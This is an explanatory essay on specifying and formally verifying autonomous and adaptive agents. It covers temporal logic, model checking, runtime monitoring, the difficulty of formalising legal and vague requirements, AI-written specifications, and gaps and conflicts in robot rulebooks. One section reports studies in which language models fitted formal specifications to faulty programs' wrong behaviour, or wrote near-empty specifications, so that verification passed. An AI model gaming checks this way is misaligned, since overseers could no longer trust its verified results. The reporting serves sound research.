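# Specifying and formally verifying the behaviour of adaptive agents in open environments

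## What does it mean to specify and verify an agent's behaviour?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, or a model of a program, meets its specification, which is a written statement of what it must and must not do. A proof covers every possible run of a system, while testing covers only some, so engineers mostly use proof where a failure could kill someone or wreck something expensive. In *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) count a driverless airport shuttle among the successes of formal verification, but they add that most of industry still writes its specifications in careful prose.

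An agent is a system that chooses its own actions, such as a robot, a pilotless aircraft or software that carries out errands. Agents are harder to verify than a shuttle on a fixed track. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) judged in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that assuring such systems remains an unsolved problem, because elaborate reasoning and complex surroundings together make behaviour hard to predict.

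A hypothetical robot inspects an office building. Farrell and colleagues describe two similar real robots, a drone for underground mines that must retrace its path and land safely after a failure, and an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. The building's owner requires that the robot never collide with anything, that it eventually inspect every alarm, and that whenever its battery is low, it eventually dock at the charging station.

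To verify the robot, an engineer first turns these sentences into formulas. The engineer also needs a model, which is a mathematical description of the robot and its building that leaves out details that seem irrelevant, such as the carpet's colour. Some omitted details, such as how slippery the carpet is, may turn out to matter. The engineer then proves that the model satisfies the formulas. Whether the physical robot will do what the owner meant also depends on how accurate the model is and how well the formulas express the owner's intent.

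Engineers distinguish verification from validation, which checks a system against what its owner meant. NASA describes product verification as proof that an end product conforms to its requirements. The usual mnemonic, which the software engineer Barry Boehm gave in 1984 and GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats, matches validation with the question "am I building the right product?" and verification with "am I building the product right?" A robot that takes three weeks to reach each alarm could pass verification against the owner's second requirement, since "eventually" sets no deadline, but it would fail validation because the owner meant it to arrive sooner.

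### Traces and temporal logic

Classically, a program counted as correct if it stopped with the right answer. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, pointed out that this leaves out programs such as operating systems, which run indefinitely and have to keep responding to requests. The software of an inspection robot is also of this kind. Pnueli described a system by its possible states, its initial states and a transition relation, which specifies the states that can follow each state. One run of the system is then a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, called a trace.

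*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of infinite traces. A system has the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set. The paper represents a run that ends by repeating its final state forever. This convention suits a robot left on its dock better than one that has to be retired.

Writing out sets of infinite traces is hopeless in practice, so engineers describe them with temporal logic. Its commonest version, linear temporal logic, adds four operators to ordinary statements about a state:

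- □p, "always p": p is true now and in every later state.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p is true now or in some later state.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true now or in some later state, and p is true in every state before that.
- X p, "next p": p is true in the next state.

"Always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) mean what they do in ordinary speech. In a note on his paper *'Sometime' is Sometimes 'Not Never'*, Leslie Lamport gives the example that if it does not always rain, then it eventually stops. In symbols, ¬□p means the same as ◇¬p, where ¬ stands for "not". The other two operators appear in "docked U charged", which requires the robot to stay on its dock until the battery is full, and "□(bumperPressed → X stopped)", which requires it to be stationary one step after any contact with its bumper.

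The owner's three requirements become:

1. □ ¬collision
2. □ (alarm → ◇ inspected)
3. □ (lowBattery → ◇ docked)

In words, the collision rule is "always, there is no collision". The alarm rule is "always, if there is an alarm, then eventually there is an inspection", and the battery rule has the same form. Sogokon and colleagues call this form the response pattern and describe it as very common. Without the outer □, the rule would cover only alarms present in the initial state. A building with several alarms needs a separate copy of the rule for each one, because otherwise an inspection of room 4 would satisfy the rule for an alarm in room 9.

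The table shows two traces for a building with one alarm, in room 4. Each cell gives the robot's position and the statements that are true in that state. "Alarm" is true only at the moment the alarm sounds.

| State | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | At the dock: docked | At the dock: docked |
| s₁ | In the corridor: alarm | In the corridor: alarm |
| s₂ | In the corridor: lowBattery | In the corridor: lowBattery |
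| s₃ | In room 4: inspected, lowBattery | In the corridor, heading back: lowBattery |
| s₄ | In the corridor: lowBattery | At the dock: docked |
| s₅, repeated for ever | At the dock: docked | At the dock: docked |

Trace A meets all three requirements. Trace B meets the collision and battery rules but breaks the alarm rule, only because the robot never sets out again after going home to charge. No single moment in trace B looks like a malfunction, and the robot's behaviour at s₄ is sensible given its low battery.

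This logic cannot express some properties that an owner might want. Sogokon and colleagues give the example "it is always possible for the robot to reach D", where D is a place on the floor plan. This property depends on the choices open to the robot at each moment, but a trace records only the choices the robot made. Computation tree logic, which has operators for "along every path" and "along at least one path", can express the property as AG EF robAtD. Timed logics can express deadlines by attaching an interval to ◇, so ◇[0,T] docked means that the robot docks within T units of time.

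### Safety and liveness

The collision rule and the alarm rule fail in different ways, which affects both how to prove them and how to watch for violations. A safety property rules out some bad thing. Alpern and Schneider defined this precisely: every trace that violates the property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. □ ¬collision is a safety property because once the robot has hit a trolley, nothing it does later can make the trace collision-free.

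A liveness property requires some good thing to happen. Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, every finite sequence of states has a continuation that satisfies the property. For example, □ (alarm → ◇ inspected) is a liveness property because, however long an alarm has gone without an inspection, one could still follow. The continuation can be any sequence of states, even one the system cannot produce, so under this definition a robot lying in a stairwell with a dead battery has not yet violated the battery rule. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) notes that a finite observation can refute a safety property but never a liveness property.

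Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "Docked until charged" requires that the robot not leave before it is charged (safety) and that it eventually be charged (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property expressible as a set of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a verifier who can handle both types can in principle handle any such property.

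The standard argument for safety is induction. If a property holds in every initial state and every transition preserves it, then it always holds. The engineer usually has to prove something stronger than the original requirement. For example, a robot moving at full speed one centimetre from a wall has not collided yet but will a moment later, so not every transition preserves "no collision". Every transition might preserve the stronger property that the distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds the braking distance.

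To prove a liveness property, the engineer looks for a whole number that falls at every step until the required event happens. After a low-battery warning, this could be the number of floor tiles between the robot and its dock. The number cannot fall below zero, so if every transition either lowers it or completes the docking, the robot eventually docks. The proof fails if someone stands in the corridor, because the robot can then wait, which is a step that doesn't lower the number.

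The technical meaning of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one. Sogokon and colleagues note that safety-critical requirements in industry often include deadlines and eventualities. Docking before the battery dies may matter a great deal for fire safety, but the battery rule as written is a liveness property. Adding a deadline would make it a safety property, because a missed deadline is visible at a definite moment and nothing can undo it.

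### Three verification techniques

Model checking is an automatic search through all the states that a model can reach. *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) traces it to temporal logic and to the discovery that, for a system with finitely many states, an algorithm can always decide whether a temporal formula holds (for richer models there may be no such algorithm). For the collision rule, the checker looks for a reachable state in which the robot and an obstacle share a tile. For the alarm rule, it looks for a reachable loop that the robot could go round for ever with an alarm unanswered, as at the end of trace B. If it finds a violation, it prints the offending trace, so engineers often use model checkers for debugging. The number of states can make the search difficult. A floor of 50 tiles, 10 battery levels and 8 alarms that are each on or off gives 50 × 10 × 2⁸ = 128,000 combinations,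 and adding one person who can stand on any tile raises that to 6.4 million. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) cites a model of a domestic robot that needed about 10 gigabytes of memory for each safety property.

In theorem proving, the engineer writes the system and the requirement as logical statements and proves that the requirement follows from the description of the system, using software that checks each step and fills in the routine ones. The method does not require listing states, so it can cover continuous motion or a building of any size. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a proof that a ground robot keeps a sufficient distance from both fixed and moving obstacles. The prover found 85% of the steps automatically, and a trained person had to supply the rest. Luckcuck and colleagues suspect that few roboticists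 use these tools because they are difficult to use.

Runtime monitoring checks a system's behaviour as it runs instead of trying to prove everything in advance. A monitor is a small program that receives events from the system and compares them with a property. It can log a mismatch, alert a person or trigger a corrective action. Because the monitor is much simpler than the robot, it is often easier to verify. Luckcuck and colleagues describe one tool whose monitors return the verdicts "true", "false", "currently true" or "currently false". For the alarm rule, the verdict would be "currently false" from the moment an alarm sounds until the inspection, but it could never become a final "false". For the collision rule, the monitor could return "false" only after the robot had hit something. A monitor that tracks distance is more useful. Farrell and colleagues describe one example, a simulated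 warehouse where monitoring covered the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker.

Most of the research uses model checking. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 and found model checking in 130 of them, runtime verification in 24 and theorem proving in 18. Temporal logic was the most common language for specifying the properties.

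### Adaptive agents

An adaptive agent chooses its own actions and also changes how it chooses them while in use. In *Designing adaptive systems using teleo-reactive agents*, Smith, Sanders and Winter found no precise definition of adaptivity in the literature, only informal notions of it as a change of function, reorganisation, optimisation or learning. They also observed that changed behaviour is in one sense an illusion, because even a learning system is a fixed program, and what looks like new behaviour is the same program in a new state.

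Their own definition starts from a set of legitimate states, in which the system and its surroundings are as intended. An outside event, such as a failed component, may move the system out of these states. The system is adaptive to that event if it is guaranteed to return to a legitimate state in finitely many steps, provided the event does not recur. The number of steps measures how well it adapts. Engineers can therefore specify and verify adaptation as a requirement, much like the alarm rule. However, the definition does not distinguish between the mechanisms by which an agent adapts, and those differences matter a great deal for verification.

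The mildest form of adaptation is reconfiguration among prepared modes. If a wheel motor weakens, the inspection robot switches to a slow mode that its designers wrote beforehand. The modes are few and known, so a verifier can check each of them and the switches between them. Luckcuck and colleagues report a project on goods-carrying robots that did this with a separate timed model for each mode. The robots executed these models directly, so their actual behaviour was the behaviour that had been verified.

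Updating beliefs or plans goes further. The robot finds a corridor blocked, marks it on its map and works out another route. Its rules for choosing a route have not changed, but they now use information that nobody had at design time. A verifier can try to prove that the rules are sound for every possible map, or can check them again whenever the map changes. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a controller that takes the second approach, rerunning model checking on each updated model of the environment to produce a revised motion plan.

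When an agent learns new behaviour, its rules change. If the robot steers with a neural network and keeps adjusting it from experience, after a month it may take corners in a way that no engineer wrote or examined. Smith and colleagues are right that the learning program itself stays fixed, so a model could in principle include every network it might produce, but there are far too many to search. A network that engineers train in advance and then freeze is also hard to verify, but it is not adaptive in this sense. Azaiez and colleagues found only 31 papers among their 181 that applied formal methods to a machine-learning component or something similar.

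### Open environments

An open environment is one whose objects, actors and events nobody can list in full at design time. Smith and colleagues use "open" more loosely, for any system that interacts with its surroundings. A thermostat is open in their sense, even though it measures only temperature. The office building is open in the stronger sense, since it will at some point contain scaffolding, a lost child, a film crew or a type of glass door that the robot's sensors do not detect.

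Researchers have often avoided the difficulty. Luckcuck and colleagues found that some work verified a robot's decisions but ignored its environment, while other work assumed the environment was static and known in advance, an assumption they consider often infeasible. Probabilistic models do better because they can represent uncertain behaviour by people and objects. But the model checker explores only behaviour to which someone has assigned a probability, so it doesn't cover unforeseen events, and the robot's rules may not specify any action for them.

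Proofs about such agents therefore rely on environment assumptions, which are statements about the surroundings that the verifier takes as given. For example, if a tenant locks room 4 and keeps the key, no program can make the robot inspect the alarm inside, so any proof of the alarm rule has to assume that a locked door will eventually open.

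## Why is the required behaviour so hard to write down?

The owner's three requirements for the inspection robot were easy to write in temporal logic because each concerns something a sensor can detect, such as a collision or a docking. Most owners will also want behaviour that is harder to define, such as keeping out of people's way or acting sensibly during a fire drill. A model checker can't check these requirements as worded. Requirements can be hard to formalise for several reasons, and a technique that addresses one often doesn't help with the others.

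### Rules written for people

When an agent takes over a job from people, a rulebook for that job usually exists already. Sogokon and colleagues describe an attempt by Webster and co-authors in 2011 to use one. Webster's team wanted evidence that the control system of a pilotless aircraft follows the UK's Rules of the Air as a human pilot would. The Rules run to about 15,000 words, far too many to formalise in full, so the team picked three passages:

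- Two aircraft that approach head-on and are in danger of colliding must each turn right.
- An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi on the apron or manoeuvring area without permission.

The team wrote these rules in temporal logic and ran a model checker on a model of the aircraft. The taxiing rule is already nearly a formula, something like □(taxiing → permission). The head-on rule first needs a definition of "danger of collision". A limit on the time to impact would do, but the passage doesn't give one, and pilots judge it from training and experience. "Near an aerodrome" also lacks a number. Some other regulations refer to what a pilot of a given skill could manage, and Sogokon and colleagues consider those impossible to formalise at present.

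Road law is vaguer still. Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code tells a driver who has overtaken to return to the left as soon as possible but without cutting in. Returning sooner makes cutting in more likely, and learner drivers need many hours of practice to balance the two. Sogokon and colleagues observe that the examiner in a driving test watches for violations of his or her own interpretation of the Code. An engineer has to write such an interpretation in symbols before the car is driven.

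Rizaldi and colleagues formalised part of German overtaking law in the theorem prover Isabelle. One rule says that a driver moving left to overtake must not endanger road users following behind. The law does not define "endangered" precisely enough for a prover, so the team had to supply a meaning, a step they called "concretisation". The word could mean that the following driver has to brake at all, that he has to brake hard, or that he would crash if he reacted slowly. A lane change that makes him brake gently would break the rule under the first reading but not under the second.

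The car-technology company Mobileye took on an even broader phrase, the "reasonable care" that drivers owe to others. Its answer, responsibility-sensitive safety, consists of five rules. A car must not hit another from behind. It must not cut in recklessly. It must treat right of way as something that others give and that it may not take. It must be careful where visibility is poor. And if it can avoid an accident without causing another, it must. Mobileye then gave the rules a mathematical form. For the first rule, the smallest safe gap between two cars in the same lane is

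d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. The formula assumes an unlucky sequence of events: the front car brakes as hard as it can, at rate B, while the rear car goes on accelerating at rate a for its whole response time ρ and then brakes at only the modest rate b.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The gap must then be about 40 metres. Raising b to 6 reduces it to 22 metres. The formula removes the ambiguity in "reasonable care", but the distance depends heavily on b, and no theorem determines how hard a reasonable driver brakes. Mobileye accepted that any reading of "reasonable care" has to follow social norms.

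Sogokon and colleagues report the criticism that these rules make sure the car does not cause an accident, and so cannot be blamed for one, when the aim should be to avoid accidents altogether. The fifth rule partly answers this objection by requiring the car to avoid a crash that would be someone else's fault if it can do so safely. Mobileye also had a practical reason to focus on blame. Engineers can guarantee a car's own conduct, but not that it will never be in an accident, because another driver may run into it at a red light. The critics still have a point, because a passenger who hears that a car has been proved safe will probably not take this to mean that any crash will be another driver's fault.

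### Requirements that do not fit a single trace

Suppose the owner wants the robot to take the shortest route to every alarm. A trace contains only the route the robot took, so we can't tell from the trace alone whether a shorter one was available. If the robot's only possible route to room 4 is ten metres long, a trace in which it takes that route meets the requirement. If engineers then give the robot a door-opening arm that lets it use an eight-metre route, the same trace fails.

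This cannot happen with a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, since each trace passes or fails on its own. Optimality of this kind is a hyperproperty, which is a set of sets of traces, so all the system's possible traces have to be judged together. Engineers can check some hyperproperties by comparing two copies of a model run side by side, but that can square the number of states. The modest floor plan's 128,000 states would become more than 16 billion. If the building never changes, engineers can avoid this by working out the shortest distances beforehand and writing them into the specification as limits. In an open environment those limits can become wrong, because the distances change whenever somebody leaves a pallet in the corridor.

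Rates and averages are also properties of many runs together, not of any single run. Sogokon and colleagues quote a 2022 Federal Aviation Administration document on pilotless aircraft, which ties acceptable risk to general aviation's fatality rates, measured in deaths per 100,000 flight hours. Robot swarms raise a related difficulty, because their useful behaviour, such as covering a field or keeping a radio network connected, comes from the interaction of many machines. An engineer can specify each robot completely without specifying that the swarm will cover the field.

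Other requirements come in degrees. Sogokon and colleagues mention the safety requirement that an oil drill's bit should not damage the pipes by repeatedly sticking and coming free. Any exact limit on the number of repeats would be somewhat arbitrary. Similarly, the inspection robot should reach alarms quickly, but any exact time limit would be somewhat arbitrary.

RELAX, a language for the requirements of adaptive systems, deals with this by allowing phrases such as "as early as possible" and "as many as possible" in place of fixed limits. It defines these phrases in fuzzy logic, where a statement's truth value can be anything from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The owner might decide that an immediate inspection scores 1, an inspection after an hour scores 0, and the score falls in a straight line between them, so that an inspection after 15 minutes scores 0.75. In the standard form of fuzzy logic,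 "and" takes the lower of two values and "always" takes the lowest value along the trace. If the robot reaches one alarm in 15 minutes and another in 45, the requirement therefore scores 0.25. The collision rule can stay strict, because the engineer decides which requirements may be relaxed. The engineer also records what in the environment makes relaxing them necessary and what the robot can measure about it.

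This is an improvement on an invented deadline, because a robot that is short of power can work a little more slowly without counting as broken. But somebody still has to choose when the score reaches zero. If it did so after ten minutes instead of an hour, the 15-minute inspection would be a complete failure rather than a fairly good result.

### Requirements that move, and components that have none

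A proof concerns a fixed formula, while the requirement behind it may change during years of use. The aviation document refers to the fatality rates that people accept in general aviation, so the limit for pilotless aircraft changes whenever the accepted rates do, even if the aircraft stays the same. Mobileye's requirements likewise change with the social norms they rely on. In the office building, a new tenant may object to a robot with a camera outside the meeting rooms, which makes the old specification wrong. In an emergency, the requirement can change within minutes. The owner who wanted the robot to inspect every alarm may want it to stay well away from the corridors once an evacuation starts.

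Learned components often never had a specification. Engineers train a neural network to recognise people because they cannot write down what a person looks like to a camera. They can write □(personAhead → detected), but they have no formula over pixel values that defines when personAhead is true. Instead of a specification, they usually have labelled examples and an accuracy target, which a network can reach in ways they did not want. For example, networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays reached high accuracy by relying on image features unrelated to the disease.

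Radiology also shows why the missing specification is hard to supply afterwards. Radiologists have never codified much of their skill, and they disagree about the finer features of an image. Anyone specifying a diagnostic network would first have to settle those disagreements, or decide to let the network vary as much as the doctors do.

### Can formalising reveal the right requirement?

These cases all support a general argument that Harper made in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* in October 2000. A member of a mailing list for safety engineers had asked how anybody could give assurance for a system that changes itself by learning, and Harper was responding to the debate that followed. He argued that developers learn from formal methods "how to define a system, not what system to define".

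He argues that a formal method supplies a notation, rules for writing well-formed designs in it, and rules for making a design more detailed without introducing errors. Like every logical system, it also needs axioms, which its users accept without proof. In engineering, some of those axioms are the initial statement of what the system should do. The method therefore cannot prove that statement correct, because every proof in the method starts from it. Developers can use the method to derive an error-free program from a satisfactory specification, but not to find out whether an error-free program's behaviour is satisfactory.

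According to Harper, knowledge of the subject fills the gap. His example is the specification of TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system for airliners, which rests on an account of how aircraft approach one another and what avoiding a collision involves. He saw no comparable theory of intelligent behaviour. At the time, he advised anyone building AI into a safety-critical product to remove it from the design, failing that to isolate it behind conventional safeguards, and failing that to leave the project.

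The usual reply is that formalising a requirement exposes its faults early, before anyone has built anything. Harper grants a good part of this, since he describes the purpose of formal specification as revealing logical errors. Two of the regulations that Sogokon and colleagues cite show how it can happen. On European railways, when the control system trips a train, it must apply the emergency brake and keep it on until the train has stopped and the driver has acknowledged the trip. The natural formula is

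□ (trip → (brake U (stopped ∧ acknowledged)))

where ∧ stands for "and". Because "until" demands an eventual acknowledgement, a train whose driver has fainted breaks the rule by standing still with its brakes on, which is surely the right thing for it to do. The author of the formula needs a weaker "until", and might not have thought about the fainted driver without writing the stronger one.

In the second example, two of Webster's passages, taken literally, conflict when two aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome, because one rule requires a turn to the right and the other permits only turns to the left. A pilot would turn right without hesitating. A tool that looks for contradictions would report the conflict, and someone at the aviation authority would have to decide which rule takes precedence.

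The reply is correct about contradictions and odd consequences, and to some extent about situations for which the rules give no action. But it does not help when a requirement is consistent and complete but still wrong. A search for logical errors would not find the problem with the robot that takes three weeks to reach an alarm, so Harper's argument still holds for that kind of mistake.

### Can AI write the specification?

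For decades, most of the effort in verification went into proof, but that is changing quickly. AI systems have produced machine-checked proofs of major open problems in mathematics, and they are also getting better at the more routine proofs that software needs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a tool whose proofs were correct 86% of the time on a standard set of programs, 16 percentage points above the previous best.

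Even when proofs are easy to produce, the specification still has to be written. A mathematical conjecture is already a precise statement, so it only needs a proof, which a small program can check regardless of who wrote it. The inspection robot has no such statement yet, and no program can check one in the same way, because it has to match what the owner meant. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) argue that as AI agents get better at code and proofs, the bottleneck becomes turning informal intent into a formal specification. Dantas and colleagues also call specification the bottleneck, and their main evidence is that language models translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of planning tasks correctly.

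Those two numbers come from Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*. They gave models descriptions of simple puzzles, such as stacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms, and asked for the same puzzle in a formal planning language, with its objects, starting state and goal. A program then checked whether the output was equivalent to the correct answer, allowing for different ways of stating the same goal. A parser accepted 96.1% of the outputs from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 94.4% described a puzzle that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right puzzle. The 34.2% is for Google's Gemma 2 27B after extra training on the task. Many of the errors were simple ones in which the models declared types of object that the supplied vocabulary did not contain, probably because other published versions of the same puzzles use them.

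Newer models score much higher than these figures. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran about 60 tasks from the same benchmark and allowed each model two rounds of repair. GPT-5.5 got 93% right, or 98% with a worked example in the prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 got every one right. Even the first attempts scored 93% or better, so the repairs explain little of the gain. The sample is small, but large enough to show that 25% or 34% no longer describes what AI can do on this task.

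The task is also fairly easy. Many of the descriptions are already nearly formal ("b1 is on the table"), and the model is given the whole vocabulary and the list of possible actions. For a real robot, producing these would be a large part of the work. When Rosa and colleagues moved to problems with durations and quantities, the newer models' outputs exactly matched the reference answer in only 7% to 25% of cases. The true accuracy could be much higher, because two different files can describe the same problem.

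Agarwal and colleagues set a harder test in May 2026. They took 581 programming contest problems and asked models to write, for each one, a formula for the valid inputs and a formula for the correct outputs. In one example, the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. A specification that only requires the number to appear at the reported position is too weak, because it also accepts the second or third occurrence. One that requires every number in the list to be larger than the one before it is too strong, because it rules out lists with repeats. To catch both kinds of mistake, the team ran each specification on cases it should accept and cases it should reject, many of which contestants had devised to break one another's programs.

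| Model | Passed all tests | Passed the tests of cases to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The two columns differ because some specifications accept everything they should but also accept something wrong. A verifier could certify a faulty program against them. The three lower models, whose weights are public, often failed earlier because their formulas did not compile. Each model had a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem, and stronger models have appeared since, so today's scores are probably higher. The finding that writing a specification is a separate skill from solving the problem may last longer than the scores. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a working program for 153 of the 187 problems for which it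 had written a wrong specification.

A model that sees the program as well as the requirement can also fit its specification to the program's errors. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 903 faulty programs, each with its requirement, without mentioning that the programs were faulty. GPT-5.5 wrote a specification consistent with the requirement in 26% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro came close. These figures are probably too low, since the team had switched off the models' extended reasoning and could not classify 42% of GPT-5.5's valid specifications. More worryingly, the faulty program passed verification against GPT-5.5's specification in 33 cases, and in 27 of those the team judged that the model had fitted the specification to the program's wrong behaviour.

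The same study suggests how that could escape notice. On correct programs, the models' specifications passed verification more often when the models were given only the program (23%) than when they were also given the requirement (18%). A specification copied from a program is easy to prove, but it can't show whether the program is right. Anyone who picks an AI tool by how often its specifications verify will therefore tend to pick one that copies the program.

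A specification can also pass by requiring almost nothing. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could describe whole systems in TLA+, a language for programs with many parts running at once. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, produced a correct description 16% of the time, or 26% when told the names the checker expected. Of the 30 descriptions from three leading models that passed, 18 had little content. In nine of these, the system never left its initial state, like a robot that satisfies the collision rule by never leaving its dock. The other nine checked only that variables held the right type of value.

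A second AI system can compare each formula with the original sentence. This catches many errors, but not yet enough to rely on. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49. In *claimcheck* (2026), leading models disputed 20% of the faithful software contracts and missed a quarter of the cases where the defect was in the requirement.

Results are better when the person who wants the system can correct the translation. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), a model translates a sentence into a timed temporal logic, and the user can correct it in plain language for up to ten rounds. Across seven models of very different sizes, users eventually accepted the translation in 72% of 280 sessions. They accepted every translation from the strongest of the small models, with an average of fewer than one correction for every three requirements.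 Experts separately checked 634 formulas that the system had accepted automatically and confirmed 629.

With that level of accuracy, the building's owner would not need to learn temporal logic. But the experts could mark those formulas right or wrong only because the original sentences had a meaning they could agree on. The German overtaking rule had no such meaning until Rizaldi's team chose one. An AI system could list several meanings of "endangered" and show lane changes that some of them allow and others forbid, which would make it easier for whoever has the authority to choose.

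## What should an agent do when its specification gives no answer?

A rulebook can fail to determine what an agent should do even when every word in it has an exact meaning. The inspection robot may meet a situation that none of its rules covers, or one in which two rules require incompatible actions.

Mathematically, an agent is a function that takes the history of its observations and returns its next action. The history matters because a robot that has just reached a closed door might sensibly wait, but after ten minutes there it should probably turn back. A function is total if it gives an output for every possible input, and partial if it gives one only for some. Division, for example, is partial because it has no value when the divisor is zero.

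Rulebooks tend to be incomplete because people write rules for the cases they think of. For example, the rule "when an obstacle clears, resume the previous task" gives no action to a robot that has just started up in front of a trolley, because it has no previous task. Engineers can't check every history of sensor readings for such gaps, because if the sensors can report eight combinations of conditions, there are more than a billion possible histories of ten steps. They therefore condense the history into a few facts, such as whether the battery is low, and write rules about those.

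A robot that stands motionless in a corridor could be there for any of four reasons:

- No rule applies to its situation, so there is a gap in the rules.
- Several rules apply and no action satisfies them all, so the rules conflict.
- The rules tell it to do nothing. "Wait" is then an output like any other, and a verifier can reason about it.
- The rules give it an action, but its program has crashed or is stuck. *Some Challenges of Specifying Concurrent Program Components* (2018) notes that an operation that waits for some condition may never finish.

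Gaps and conflicts in the rules both produce an empty response, meaning the agent has no action to take. Someone can repair a gap by writing a new rule, and a conflict by deciding which rule gives way. A programmer has to fix a crash, while deliberate waiting may need no repair.

When an automatic check cannot read a file after a software agent has run, the agent may have damaged the file or the check may be broken, and the file can look the same either way. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) distinguishes the two cases using a list, written before the run, of what the agent may not change. It attributes the failure to the checking system if the unreadable file is on the list, and to the agent's work otherwise.

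### Eight situations for one robot

Suppose the inspection robot has three rules:

1. If there is an obstacle, stop.
2. If the battery is low, go to the dock.
3. If there is an alarm and the battery is not low, go to the alarm.

Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations. The last column of the table shows what the robot does after its specification is repaired with a priority order (obstacle, then battery, then alarm) and a default action (patrol).

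| Obstacle | Low battery | Alarm | Actions the rules require | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | None | Patrol |
| No | No | Yes | Go to the alarm | Go to the alarm |
| No | Yes | No | Go to the dock | Go to the dock |
| No | Yes | Yes | Go to the dock | Go to the dock |
| Yes | No | No | Stop | Stop |
| Yes | No | Yes | Stop; go to the alarm | Stop |
| Yes | Yes | No | Stop; go to the dock | Stop |
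| Yes | Yes | Yes | Stop; go to the dock | Stop |

The original rules prescribe a single action in four rows, conflicting actions in three and no action in one. The row with no action is the one where nothing is happening, which is probably most of the robot's day. This gap is easy to miss because people usually write rules about events. The conflicts also come from an oversight. Whoever wrote the alarm rule foresaw a clash with the battery rule and added an exception, but nobody did the same for obstacles.

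The robot needs both the priority order, to resolve the three conflicts, and the default, to fill the gap. Its rules then give exactly one action in every row.

The repaired rules can still lead to bad actions. If someone leaves a pallet in the corridor while the battery is low, the rules keep the robot stopped in front of it until the battery dies. The obstacle rule causes this by requiring a single action when it only needs to forbid one. The rule "If there is an obstacle, do not move towards it" would let the robot return to its dock by another route, which satisfies both rules without a priority order.

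Each new condition doubles the number of rows in the table. Suppose the owner adds a fourth condition, an evacuation, but no rule for it. Every old row now appears twice, so the 16 rows contain six conflicts and two gaps. The other eight rows each give a single action, and one of them sends the robot to an alarm during an evacuation. The owner could add the rule "in an evacuation, pull into the nearest room". This would fill one of the gaps but conflict with the existing rules in seven rows. The table would then have five rows with a single action, ten with conflicts and one with a gap.

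A table with one row for each combination of ten yes/no conditions has 1,024 rows, and with 20 conditions it has more than a million. A list of rules in priority order, ending with a default, still gives one action for every row. But the owner has to decide where each new rule goes in the order, and nobody will look at most of the rows that the decision affects.

The table also assumes that every condition is known. If the battery sensor can return no reading, "low battery" has three possible values, and if all three sensors can fail this way, the table needs 27 rows. A cable that the robot's sensors cannot detect adds no row. The robot instead follows one of the "no obstacle" rows, where the rules do give an answer, but the wrong one.

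### Exceptions and deadlines

Real rules have exceptions and time limits, which make empty responses harder to spot. Researchers at York, Toronto and elsewhere have developed a language close to English for writing social, legal and ethical rules for robots. Rules take the form "when" something happens, "then" do something within a certain time, "unless" an exception holds. An exception may have its own response or none.

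*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that helps patients dress. When a patient asks for help, the robot must start within ten minutes unless the curtains are open. This exception protects the patient's privacy but doesn't specify what the robot should do instead, so while the curtains are open, the robot could leave the patient undressed all morning without breaking the rule. Adding "then close the curtains" would fill this gap, but Feng and colleagues also mention a patient with claustrophobia who insists on keeping them open.

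Time limits can create conflicts between rules that look unrelated. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. If the user has fallen, it must call within four minutes, unless the user does not agree, in which case it must not call during that time. If both happen at once and the user does not agree to the call, the robot cannot follow both rules.

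Suppose the user falls at noon and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01. The smoke rule requires a call by 12:03, while the fall rule forbids one before 12:04. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. Since the smoke rule allows two minutes, the robot would always have time to call. This removes the contradiction, but a user who has fallen in a burning kitchen might still wait a minute for no good reason. An explicit exception for smoke would let the robot call at once.

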